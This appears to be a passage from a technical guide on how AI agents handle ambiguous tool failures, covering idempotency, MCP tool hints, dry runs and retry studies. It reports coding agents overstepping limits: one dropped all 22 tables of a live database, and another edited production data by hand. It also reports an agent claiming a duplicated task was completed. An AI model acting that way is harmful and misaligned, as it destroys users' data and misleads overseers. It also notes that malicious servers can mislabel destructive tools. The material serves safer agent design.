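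UndoBench's schema migration changes a database's structure rather than its values. In the main experiment, it had a duplicate rate of 0.0% under naive retry because a uniqueness constraint in SQLite blocked each second attempt. However, the agent recovered from the lost acknowledgement in only 52.1% of the trials in which it could complete the migration without a fault. This may be because the small models in this experiment took the constraint error to mean that the migration had failed. A tool can make this misreading less likely by translating the error into a message that the migration was already applied.

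Recovery was worse when the fault occurred partway through a migration. In a later experiment with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the database had created part of a table but had not committed the matching metadata. None of the four recovery methods Sah and colleagues tried could then complete the migration, including one that checked the database before retrying. A record of applied migrations is therefore reliable only if it commits together with the change. MySQL commits most schema changes immediately, so teams using it can't put both in one transaction, but they can split the migration into small steps and check the structure before each one.

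### When an idempotent write still does harm

An idempotent write can send a notification each time it runs. Suppose an agent sets an order's status to "shipped", gets a timeout and sets it again. The second request leaves the status unchanged, but if the service emails the customer for every such request, the customer receives two emails. HTTP's definition of idempotence allows this, just as it allows a second log entry. The service can avoid the second email by notifying customers only when the status changes. Until it does, the team should classify the operation by the repeated email, not the unchanged status, which is why the procedure above includes checking whether a second execution sends anything.

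A late retry can also overwrite someone else's change. An agent sets a product's price to 100, the service saves it, and the reply gets lost. A colleague then raises the price to 120. When the agent retries, the price goes back to 100. The agent's two requests were identical and idempotent, and neither the agent nor the colleague sees an error.

An operation f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x). This definition does not cover f(g(f(x))), where g is the colleague's change. Here g sets the price to 120, and the second f undoes that. Even without a retry, the agent can overwrite the colleague's change if its original request commits after the colleague's.

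A version check blocks both, as long as every attempt carries the ETag fetched before the first attempt. If the harness fetches a fresh ETag for each retry, it will get the ETag of the colleague's version, and the server will accept the overwrite. Checking the version is also safer than checking the old value. With the rule "set the price to 100 if it is 90", the retry would still go through if the colleague had put the price back to 90.

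Restoring an old price is not a duplicate effect, so LIMBO's 0.0% for idempotent writes is no evidence about how often agents do this.

### What the Model Context Protocol tells a client

A harness needs access to such a classification to apply it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common format for describing tools to agents. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness calls them. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

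A server can attach hints to each tool. A post by the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their meanings and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or replace things, as opposed to only adding them | true |
| idempotentHint | Calling the tool again with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |

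A fourth hint, openWorldHint, indicates whether a tool may contact outside systems and defaults to true. Under these defaults, a client should assume that a tool without hints makes changes, possibly destructive ones, and is unsafe to repeat. The defaults appear to be current, since Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the revision of 28 July 2026, lists no change to the hints.

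The maintainers give "safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client may use idempotentHint. The hint applies only to calls with the same arguments, so it does not cover a retry in which the model changes them slightly.

destructiveHint is easy to misread. The maintainers advise servers to set it to false for tools that only add things. A tool that charges a card adds a charge, and a tool that sends email adds a message, so an honest developer could mark both as non-destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then run them without asking. Conversely, documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, marks a tool that deletes a user account as both destructive and idempotent, because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. Neither hint can stand in for the reversibility column in a team's own table.

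The hints are advisory because the server's developer writes them and the protocol does not check them. A malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an honest developer can overlook a notification and mistakenly mark a tool as idempotent. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for MCP's C# kit, warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a hint it could not trust. The maintainers answer that each client can decide how far to trust a server, and they rely on stricter controls for guarantees.

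A harness should retry automatically based on idempotentHint only if its team runs the server or has tested the tool. A hint that is wrongly "false" does less harm than one that is wrongly "true", because it only leads to an unnecessary check. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Even accurate hints leave out much of the classification, including whether a tool accepts a key, which query finds its effects, and how soon those effects become visible. Li proposes adding a standard key argument, a declared read-back for every write, and documented limits on how long effects take to appear and how long requests stay in progress. Meanwhile, a team that runs both the server and the client can put this information in MCP's custom metadata field, although other clients will ignore it.

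This information matters more after the July revision, which removed a client's ability to reconnect after a broken connection and receive the messages it had missed. According to the changelog, a client that loses a response stream must now send the request again with a new request ID. A server that has already charged the card can't recognise the repeat by that ID, so a charge tool needs an idempotency key or another stable identifier among its arguments.

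## Confirming an action without performing it again

An agent that wants proof that an action worked can usually look at its outcome. Several common mistakes come from repeating the action instead:

- An agent resubmits a sign-up form to see whether the site replies "already exists". If the site allows duplicates, it creates a second account. Searching for the account would have answered the question.
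- An agent re-runs an install script to see it finish without errors. If the script adds a line to a configuration file, the file now has that line twice, and the script still reports no errors. The agent could have read the file or, for a migration, the database's table definitions.
- An agent sends a second test message to check that customers receive notifications, and they receive two. The mail service's delivery log would have shown what happened to the first.
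- An agent clicks Submit again because the screen looks unchanged, and places a second order. The account's order history would have shown the first.

Repeating an action also gives only weak evidence about whether the first attempt worked. If an agent sends a second test message and it arrives, the agent knows that the mail service works now, but not whether it delivered the first message.

### When a repeat is a valid test

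Repeating an operation can be a valid test if the operation is guarded or naturally idempotent. For example, if an agent re-runs a guarded migration, the database ends up with the change applied once, whether or not the first run worked. This is fine if the agent wants the migration applied in any case. If it only wants to know whether the first run worked, it should query the table of applied migrations.

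An agent can repeat an action without duplicating its effect and still not know the outcome. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared ways of handling agents' tool calls after lost or delayed responses. One method suppressed repeated effects but did not compare its own record of actions with the target system (reconciliation). In 100 trials on Linux, it caused no duplicates but left the outcome ambiguous in all of them. A method with reconciliation also caused no duplicates and resolved the outcome every time.

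Even a clear reply may not confirm everything the agent needs to know. An "already exists" error shows that a matching record exists, but a colleague may have created it, or the agent's first attempt may have left some fields empty. The `migrate deploy` command in Prisma, a database toolkit, has a similar limit. It applies only pending migrations. According to Prisma's *Development and production*, it does not detect drift, which is a difference between the live database and the structure the migrations should have produced. If a second run finds nothing to apply, the agent knows that Prisma has recorded the migrations as applied, but not that the tables are correct.

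A late repeat of an idempotent write can undo a colleague's change. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) applied Porcupine, a program that checks whether a record of operations fits a set of rules, to 156 histories of tool calls. Porcupine rejected six histories when the rules treated every call as a separate request, and 20, including those six, when the rules also accounted for which calls repeated the same intention. A late overwrite can be valid as a new call but wrong as a repeat of finished work, so the error may not be visible in the tool's own log.

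### Evidence from coding and computer-use agents

No published study appears to measure how often agents duplicate effects by repeating an action to confirm it. Studies of computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, clicks and typing, come closest, but they count repeated actions without checking whether an effect occurred twice. *BrowserForge* (2026) classified 100 runs by a small web agent, 29 of them as click loops, in which the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page did not change. Most of these clicks probably missed their target and had no effect. *AgentSynth* (2025) also reports that agents often repeat the same incorrect click.

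A click may have worked even if the screen appears unchanged. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent whose software compares the page before and after each action. At first, the comparison covered only the main page, not the frames embedded in it. After a successful click inside a frame, the model received the message "no detectable change" and abandoned the action. Another model might have clicked again, which could duplicate a payment, since payment forms often sit in such frames.

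Some methods for stopping agents from repeating actions in a loop could make duplicates more likely. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) includes a loop breaker that directs the agent to switch to a keyboard shortcut, a menu or the command line when an action repeatedly produces no visible change. This is sensible if a button is broken, but if the first click submitted an order, the keyboard shortcut submits another. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that misread their situation, gives full marks to an agent that notices its repetition and tries something different, such as changing the action's parameters. Its rubric does not cover whether the earlier action had worked. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) generates training examples of ineffective actions that leave the screen unchanged, which could lead a model to treat every unchanged screen as a sign of failure.

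Waiting and looking again is a better first response than repeating the action. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a computer-use agent to wait and take successive screenshots, because some applications are slow to respond. If nothing appears after it places an order, the agent can open the order history in a new tab. WebFovea's software reads back the actual value of a text box after filling it in. Accurate feedback alone did not change the model's behaviour, so *WebFovea* combines it with budgets that the software enforces.

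The evidence for coding agents consists of individual reports. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that had written a fix for code meant to mark a show as live automatically. The agent then changed the show's status by hand in the production database. That show was the only available test of the fix, so nobody could tell whether the code would have worked, and the same function broke three more times that night. The case shows how an agent can destroy evidence by performing an action itself instead of watching whether the code performs it, although no effect was duplicated.

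### Checks that change state

Some checks have effects even though they look like reads.

| Check | What it may change | Read-only substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Open an "approve" or "unsubscribe" link to see whether it works | Approves the request or ends the subscription | Read the link's address without opening it, and look up the record's status |
| Fetch an email to see whether it arrived | Marks it as read, so a script that looks for unread mail skips it | Search the message headers, or use IMAP's BODY.PEEK, which leaves the message unread |
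| Receive a message from a queue to see whether it is there | Removes it, or hides it for a while from the program that should process it | Use the queue's peek operation if it has one, or read the message count |
| Open a one-time link to see whether it is valid | Uses up the link | Look up whether the service issued the link and whether anyone has used it |
| Run a test suite against a live database | Inserts or deletes real rows | Query the database through an account that can only read, and run the tests on a disposable copy |

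In a well-known case of links with effects, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator in May 2005. The program sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Within two days, users of Backpack, an online organiser from 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog Signal v. Noise, explains that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links labelled "delete this". It ignored confirmation pop-ups, and because it ran in the user's own browser, a login page was no protection. Some commenters on the post found that the program kept signing them out of their webmail by following the sign-out link.

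The HTTP standard already advised against GET requests that do more than retrieve information. Willison (2005) points out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that its wording, "SHOULD NOT", allows exceptions for valid reasons. 37signals and Google had both made assumptions that turned out to be unsafe. Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, acknowledged that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links. Google's program skipped links containing a question mark because the company assumed that links that perform actions would usually have one. Google's Marissa Mayer conceded that this assumption might be wrong.

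A browser agent that opens links while logged in as its user runs the same risk. A view-only account protects against this better than instructing the agent to be careful.

Command names can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a developer's report about a coding agent running Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, the agent was repairing a personal project's database and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two database structures. For some comparisons, Prisma resets a disposable second database, called a shadow database, and re-runs the migrations there. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

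Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns developers not to use the same address for the live and shadow databases. The comparison needs a shadow database only when one side is a folder of migrations, so the agent could have compared the live database with a schema file instead. An account without permission to drop tables would have limited the damage in either case. Prisma has since announced that version 8 has no shadow database or reset command, because coding agents kept wiping production databases.

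*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) evaluates agents' clicks by what they would do. To prevent lasting effects from these test clicks, its probe blocks page navigation and every request other than a GET. Page views and analytics could still leave records in the database, so the server also rolls back each request's database transaction. A team can copy the rollback only on a server it controls.

### Sandboxes and test modes

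An agent that needs to know whether a checkout page accepts orders can place one in a sandbox, a separate environment where orders and payments are not real. Payment companies such as Stripe offer test modes with separate credentials and test card numbers. An agent can also test notifications by sending one to a mailbox that the team owns.

A successful test order in a sandbox is good evidence that the checkout code works, but it doesn't show whether a particular customer's order went through, because the sandbox keeps separate records. The test may also miss problems that occur only with real cards, such as a bank's fraud checks declining the payment.

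A test environment has to be separated from the live version of every connected service. If a team fills a test shop with a copy of its customer data and leaves it connected to the live mail service, a test order can email a real customer. The agent should also have only test credentials, because a test order placed with a live key may be a real purchase.

### What dry runs evaluate

In a dry run, a tool is supposed to report what it would do without doing it. Tools differ greatly in how much of the work they do before stopping.

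| Dry run | What it evaluates | What it skips | What it may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | Differences between a configuration and existing objects | The changes themselves, and errors that appear only when a provider makes them | Anything changed by programs that the configuration uses to fetch data |
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=client` | The object that the client would send | The server's validation and admission checks | Nothing on the server |
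| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Defaults, merging, validation and admission checks | Storage and everything after it, such as starting the program | Anything changed by a webhook with a wrong declaration |
| `ansible-playbook --check` | Changes by modules that support the mode | Modules without support, and some tasks that depend on earlier results | Anything changed by tasks that the author exempted |
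| EC2 `DryRun` | Whether the caller has permission | The request itself | Nothing in EC2, though AWS may log the call |
| A rolled-back PostgreSQL transaction | The statements, on real data | The commit, and constraints deferred until then | Sequences, and effects outside the database |

HashiCorp's Terraform creates servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. According to *terraform plan command*, `plan` reads the existing objects, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes that would make them match. A configuration can also fetch data from an outside program, which Terraform runs again each time it refreshes its information. Terraform's *External Data Source* states that such a program should have no observable side effects, so the program's author has to ensure that it has none. In a forum thread titled *Terraform data external resource bash script executing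 while run terraform plan*, a user asked how to stop a script from running during both planning and applying. If a script like that sent an email, planning would send one copy and applying would send another.

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, has two kinds of dry run, one of which checks much more than the other. The client-side version never sends the request to the server. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), only the server validates the names of custom resources, so a client-side dry run can accept a name that the server will reject. The server-side version processes the request as usual but stops before storing it. It does not start the program, so it can pass even if the software version named in the request does not exist.

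The server-side version also runs admission controllers, which can reject or alter a request. Some of these call webhooks, outside programs that may have side effects, such as adding an entry to an inventory. Kubernetes rejects the dry run unless the webhook's owner has declared that the webhook has no side effects or suppresses them during dry runs. A user of Elastic's Kubernetes software described such a rejection in *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, where the configuration listed the webhook's side effects as "Unknown". If an owner wrongly declares "None", the side effects will still occur during a dry run.

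Other details of the Kubernetes interface matter to agents:

- Adding `?dryRun=All` to a request makes it a dry run, but `?dryRun` without a value executes it for real.
- A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so a team can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent rehearse a change but not make it.
- The real run will probably generate different identifiers and network addresses, so an agent should not copy these from a dry run into later steps.

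An agent can also use a server-side dry run instead of taking the risk of resubmitting a form to see whether it says "already exists". *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, specifies that a dry-run attempt to create an existing object returns an AlreadyExists error. If the object is missing, the dry run does not create it.

Ansible, which runs lists of tasks on remote machines, has a dry run called check mode. Ansible's *Validating tasks* warns that modules, the units of code that carry out tasks, "report nothing and do nothing" if they don't support check mode. An empty report may therefore mean that a module cannot predict its changes, not that there are none. A task's author can also set `check_mode: false`, which makes Ansible run that task for real even during a check. An agent should search for this setting before it starts a check.

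For EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, a dry run checks only permissions and always returns an error. According to AWS's *dryRun*, the error is DryRunOperation if the caller has permission and UnauthorizedOperation if not. A harness that treats every error as a failure could misread DryRunOperation and try again. A permitted request can still fail, because Amazon may have no free servers of the requested type. In KMS, Amazon's service for encryption keys, AWS also validates the request's parameters during a dry run and records the call in an audit log.

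### Rehearsing a migration

PostgreSQL can undo most changes to a database's structure, so a team can rehearse a migration in a transaction and then roll it back. The database executes the statements on real data and reports problems such as duplicate values in a column that should be unique. It checks some constraints only at commit, so the rehearsal won't test them unless the script runs `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback.

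The rollback does not reset sequences, the counters PostgreSQL uses to number new rows. PostgreSQL's *9.17. Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that the database does not reclaim numbers from an aborted transaction, because reclaiming them would force other transactions to wait. If a rehearsal inserts ten orders starting at number 5001, the next real order gets number 5011, which leaves a gap that is usually harmless.

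A migration can do more damage with `setval`, which sets a counter directly. The new value is immediately visible to other transactions and survives a rollback. If a rehearsal sets the order counter back to 1, new orders will fail whenever they are given a number that an older order already has. Lane adds in *pgsql* that the results of these functions are not guaranteed to persist until the transaction commits. An agent should therefore not give another system an order number from a rehearsal, since PostgreSQL might issue that number again after a crash.

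Rehearsing on a live database can also disrupt its users. Some structural changes block every other query on a table until the transaction ends, so a ten-minute rehearsal could make the table unavailable for that long. If a database function sends a web request during the rehearsal, rolling back the transaction does not undo the request.

MySQL is much less suitable for this method because it commits the open transaction before most structural changes. Suppose a team tries to rehearse the earlier 10% rise in balances together with a new column:

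```sql
START TRANSACTION;
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance * 1.10;
ALTER TABLE accounts ADD COLUMN raised_on DATE;
ROLLBACK;
```

The ALTER statement commits the UPDATE, so the ROLLBACK cannot undo it. A balance of 100 stays at 110 after the dry run. When the team runs the migration for real, the UPDATE adds another 10% and the balance becomes 121, so the dry run has caused a duplicate effect.

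It is safer to restore a recent backup into a separate database that can't reach live mail or payment services, and rehearse there. This works for both systems and doesn't change the live tables.

### Predicting a change and confirming it

A dry run predicts what an action would do. Repeating the dry run after the action can confirm that the change happened, but only if it compares the desired state with the actual state. `terraform plan` does this, and so does `kubectl diff`, which compares the live object with the result of a server-side dry run. EC2's `DryRun` parameter doesn't, so it returns `DryRunOperation` both before and after an agent launches a server.

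Suppose an agent has to update an online shop on Kubernetes from version 1.4 to version 1.5. The shop's configuration file specifies version 1.5 and three running copies.

1. At 10:00, the agent runs `kubectl diff`. The only difference is the version number, as expected.
2. At 10:05, a colleague raises the number of copies from three to six to cope with a sale.
3. At 10:10, the agent applies its file. The shop moves to version 1.5, but the number of copies drops back to three.

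The prediction made at 10:00 was out of date ten minutes later. The agent could have avoided acting on it by using a version check, which in Kubernetes means sending the object's `resourceVersion` with the update. After a 409 error, it would have run the diff again, noticed the colleague's change and put six copies in its file.

Suppose the agent then applies the corrected file, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. It can run `kubectl diff` again. If there are no differences, Kubernetes has stored the new configuration, and the agent doesn't need to apply it again. The new version may still fail to start, which the diff wouldn't show because it only compares configuration. To check for this, the agent can follow the rollout with `kubectl rollout status` and read the version number from the shop itself. All of these checks are read-only.

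Terraform can save a plan and apply exactly that plan later, but it rejects the plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since. As a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* explains, this test depends only on the record, so a change with no practical importance can invalidate a plan. The test can also miss a change that a colleague made directly at the cloud provider if nobody has updated the record. HashiCorp advises teams to check the final plan again before applying it.

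To confirm a change with Terraform, an agent can run `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode`. The command returns 0 for no pending changes, 1 for an error and 2 for pending changes. Without the option, `terraform plan` also returns 0 when it finds changes.

Both answers depend on what Terraform can read. With `-refresh=false`, it ignores changes made outside Terraform, so it can report "no changes" when the real server differs from the configuration. A more dangerous error occurs when its credentials let it create an object but not read it. HashiCorp explains that some providers then return "not found", and Terraform plans to create the object again. An agent that applies this plan may create a duplicate.

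An email or a charge usually has no desired state that the agent can compare with the current one. A mail service's dry run might check the address and the template, so it would approve the message whether or not the agent had already sent it. The agent has to look for a record of the event instead, and the result can depend on which query it uses. Li's LIMBO has a list of recent tickets that is always current and a ticket search that lags by two minutes, so an agent that uses the search may wrongly conclude that a ticket is missing.

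The query should check the whole intended result, which Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call the postcondition. For an invoice, they require that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a check for the row alone would accept a half-finished record. In another of their tasks, the agent activates a customer's account and sends exactly one welcome message. Their postcondition for this task covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so it would hold even if the customer had received two. To confirm that something happened only once, the agent needs to count the matching records.

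Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also let a check return true, false or "unknown". An agent should use "unknown" when a query fails or when a recent effect may not be visible yet.

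## Choosing to check, wait, retry or ask after an unclear failure

An agent that checks for an effect after a timeout and finds nothing can check again later, resend the request, ask a person or leave the action undone. Resending may create a duplicate, but leaving the action undone may mean that something needed, such as a renewal, never happens.

### When a retry is safe

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) allows a retry in two situations: when the retry carries a valid idempotency key, or when the evidence rules out both that the original action has already taken effect and that it could still do so later.

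Let W be the set of states that fit both what the agent has observed and what the service guarantees. Without a key, the agent may retry only if W contains at least one state and, in every state in W, the original attempt has ended and left no effect. If a service reports that it never executed a charge and then lists that charge, no state fits the evidence, so the second condition holds trivially. Liu and colleagues treat such contradictory evidence as an error.

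An empty look-up rarely meets this condition, because it fits three different states. RetryBench presents a model with a timeout and an empty look-up in one of four software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. The model makes one choice, and a simulator works out the result in each state:

| The agent's choice | The original failed for good | The original is still in progress | The original took effect, but the look-up lags |
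|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One effect | One effect | One effect |
| Retry with no key or a different key | One effect | Two effects | Two effects |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unknown | No effect, and the matter stays open | One effect, and the matter stays open | One effect, and the matter stays open |
| Treat the action as done | No effect, and a false report | One effect | One effect |

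A retry without the original key creates a duplicate in two of the three states. Liu and colleagues weight the states equally, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often such retries create duplicates in practice. They classify the retry as unsupported even in the first state, where it works, because the agent would have retried on the same evidence in the other two. Waiting brings no new information in RetryBench, but a real agent can check again later.

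The rule concerns operations that create something new each time, not naturally idempotent writes.

A retry that cannot create a duplicate may still be wrong. *Permission to Retry* (2026) separates three questions for an agent that resumes a task: whether it is authorised to send the request now, whether an earlier request can still take effect, and whether durable evidence establishes what happened. Suppose a customer cancels a subscription while the agent is waiting to find out whether the renewal charge went through. A retry with a valid idempotency key would charge the customer only once, but for a subscription they no longer want.

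### The steps in order

After an unclear failure, an agent or its harness can go through these steps:

1. Record the original request, including its arguments, its key if it had one, and the time it was sent. Hold back any step that depends on the result, such as telling the finance team that the customer has paid. Continue with unrelated work.
2. If the original carried a key that is still valid, check that the action is still wanted and send the identical request with the same key.
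3. Otherwise, look for the whole intended effect. If it is there, stop.
4. If some or all of it is missing, find out how long the service can keep a request in progress and how long a completed effect can take to appear. Wait until both periods have passed, and look again.
5. If the effect is still missing, check that the action is still wanted and send only the missing part.
6. If the service documents no such limits, or offers no way to look up the effect, do not send the request again. Ask a person, or report the outcome as unknown.

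A status query can shorten step 4 if it distinguishes a request in progress from one that has permanently failed. In RetryBench, the authoritative look-up returns "not executed" only after the original attempt has ended without an effect, so the agent can retry immediately. A list of recent charges doesn't show requests in progress, so it can't confirm that the original attempt has ended.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rules in a simulation of 37 cases. A case counted as complete only if the goal held in every state consistent with the evidence and no request in progress could spoil it. A program that stopped immediately completed 2 cases. Simple rules for checking, waiting and retrying completed 28, and so did a planner that searched several steps ahead. The planner spent 9.5 seconds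 in total choosing actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of simple rules. A team probably doesn't need an elaborate planner for tasks as small as these.

Small models may need the rules to run in code. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave two open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, the evidence and a list of possible actions. A checker blocked every unsafe proposal, 317 of 399 in all, and the models completed 9 of 58 cases. When the models also saw the planner's recommended next action, they completed 30 cases, and the checker blocked 123 of 272 proposals. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether recommendations from the simple rules would have helped as much. Their programs had a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, which real services do not provide.

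### Verify-before-retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put the check and the retry in a wrapper around each tool. The wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the request with a key.
2. If the service reports success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes that on and stops.
3. If the response is ambiguous, it pauses and then runs a read-only check of the intended result.
4. If the check returns "true", the wrapper reports success without retrying.
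5. If the check returns "unknown", the wrapper sends nothing and returns to step 2.
6. If the check returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key and returns to step 2.
7. When it reaches its limit on attempts, it reports failure.

The last step of the published procedure needs a change before a team copies it. If every check returned "unknown", the procedure reports "failure", and the model may then start the action again. The procedure can also end right after its last retry without reading the reply, so it can report failure for a retry that worked. The wrapper should read that reply and return "unknown" if it still can't tell whether the action worked.

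Under the rule from RetryBench, an empty look-up should count as "unknown" until the original request can no longer take effect. If the wrapper treats it as "false" and the service ignores idempotency keys, the wrapper will retry, and the action will happen twice if the original request commits late.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They ran two tasks, customer activation and invoicing, 25 times each per method at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and 25% of effects were slow to appear.

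| Task | Fault level | Success without → with wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The wrapper would help an ordinary agent less than these results suggest. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues instructed the baseline agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the experiment compares the combination of checking and keys against deliberately careless retries. For customer activation at the low and medium levels, the fall in duplicates just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050 and 0.062), although the paper's summary describes it as significant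 in every setting.

Li tried a similar wrapper in LIMBO with four models, without telling them to be careless. The wrapper raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four. For the other three, the rate stayed the same or fell by one percentage point. Stronger models usually check before retrying even without the wrapper.

In a separate test on customer activation, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs, the full wrapper in about 72%, and the baseline in 58%. The difference between the two wrappers may be due to chance. It may also reflect the simulator, in which a timeout occurs only after the service has begun to process the request. Never retrying does little harm when few requests are lost, but it would do much more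 on a network that often dropped them.

### Why checking alone cannot guarantee one effect

Suppose the payment service in the renewal example does not accept keys and is working through a backlog:

| Time | Agent | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Requests a $1,200 charge | Puts the request in a queue |
| 10:00:30 | Gets a timeout | Still has the request in its queue |
| 10:00:35 | Lists the customer's charges and finds none | Returns an accurate list |
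| 10:00:40 | Requests the charge again | Sends this request to an idle server, which charges the card |
| 10:00:45 | Lists the charges again and finds one | Returns an accurate list |
| 10:01:30 | Has moved on to other work | Executes the original request and charges the card again |

The customer has now paid $2,400. The agent checked before and after the retry, and both lists were correct when it read them. In the LIMBO run where it published an announcement twice, Claude Opus 5.5 also checked the list a second time and reported the task as completed.

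Li proves that no amount of care with look-ups can remove this risk. The result, Proposition 1 in the LIMBO paper, applies to a write that is not idempotent and does not accept a key. It covers any policy that decides only from what the agent observes, and it compares two cases:

- In the first case, the service never executes the original request. To complete the task, the agent has to send it again. Suppose the policy always does so within some time T after the timeout.
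- In the second case, the service executes the original request after a delay longer than T plus the time an effect takes to become visible. Until then, every look-up returns exactly what it would have returned in the first case.

Until the agent retries in the first case, it has the same information in both, so it also retries in the second. The original request then takes effect too, and the action happens twice. Having the agent wait longer before retrying only increases T, and a longer delay will still cause a duplicate. A better model can't avoid the problem either, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy reasons.

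The proof relies on three conditions, and the agent has a solution if any one of them is removed. If the service accepts keys, the original request and the retry can use the same key, and the service will execute only one of the two requests. If the delay has a known limit, the agent can wait until that limit has passed. If the agent doesn't have to complete the task by itself in the first case, it can ask someone with access to the service's internal logs.

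LIMBO's agents often checked too early. In 297 episodes with a late commit, the agent resent the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these episodes ended with a duplicate. In another 123, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Waiting did not cause the higher rate, since nearly all of these agents were using services whose look-ups lag. They waited for the documented lag but counted from the timeout, whereas the lag starts when the effect occurs. If a mail service sends a message 90 seconds after the request and its Sent folder lags by two minutes, the message may not appear until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits two minutes checks at 150 seconds, when the message may still be missing.

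The agents still needed to know about the lag. When Li removed all statements about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate in a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%. Warning the agents that a write was not idempotent did not help. The duplicate rate with that warning was 24%.

### How long to wait

If a service finishes or discards every request within time Δ, and a completed effect becomes visible within a further λ, a check is conclusive once Δ + λ has passed since the request. Suppose the payment service guarantees a Δ of 120 seconds and its list of charges lags by up to 10 seconds. The agent in the timeline should then check at 10:02:10, when it would find the original charge and not need to retry.

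Li measured the overhead of waiting in an experiment with four models. When an agent tried to repeat an identical write after an unclear failure, a wrapper held the repeat back until an assumed limit and the documented lag had passed. It then checked for the effect and sent the write only if the effect was missing.

| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds: exactly-once success | Minutes per episode | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours: exactly-once success | Minutes per episode |
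|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Assume 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Assume 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Assume 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Assume 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| Assume 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, an assumed limit of one minute barely reduced duplicates. A limit of two minutes nearly eliminated them and added less than a minute to the average episode. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour limit was too short in 18% of simulated cases, and every agent that resent the write in those cases caused a duplicate.

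A wrapper given the exact time each request would take effect reached 99% in 19.5 minutes per episode. A fixed one-hour wait took much longer on average and did worse, because it was far too long for most requests and too short for some. With services that accepted keys on every write, a wrapper that attached the keys reached 94% in 1.5 minutes.

The percentages for variable delays depend on the distribution Li chose, but under any distribution, waiting is a good remedy if the delay has a short, guaranteed limit. Past experience doesn't guarantee one, because a service that has always finished within two minutes may take an hour during an outage, when timeouts are also most common. Few services document a limit, but a team that runs its own service can create one by putting an expiry time in each request and having the service check it in the same transaction as the write.

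Sometimes an agent can't learn the outcome from a query because there is no outcome yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed have conflicting information about a payment. The agent can ship the goods, refund the customer, try to collect the payment again, wait or ask an analyst. An authoritative query returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed, and the goods must ship within eight minutes.

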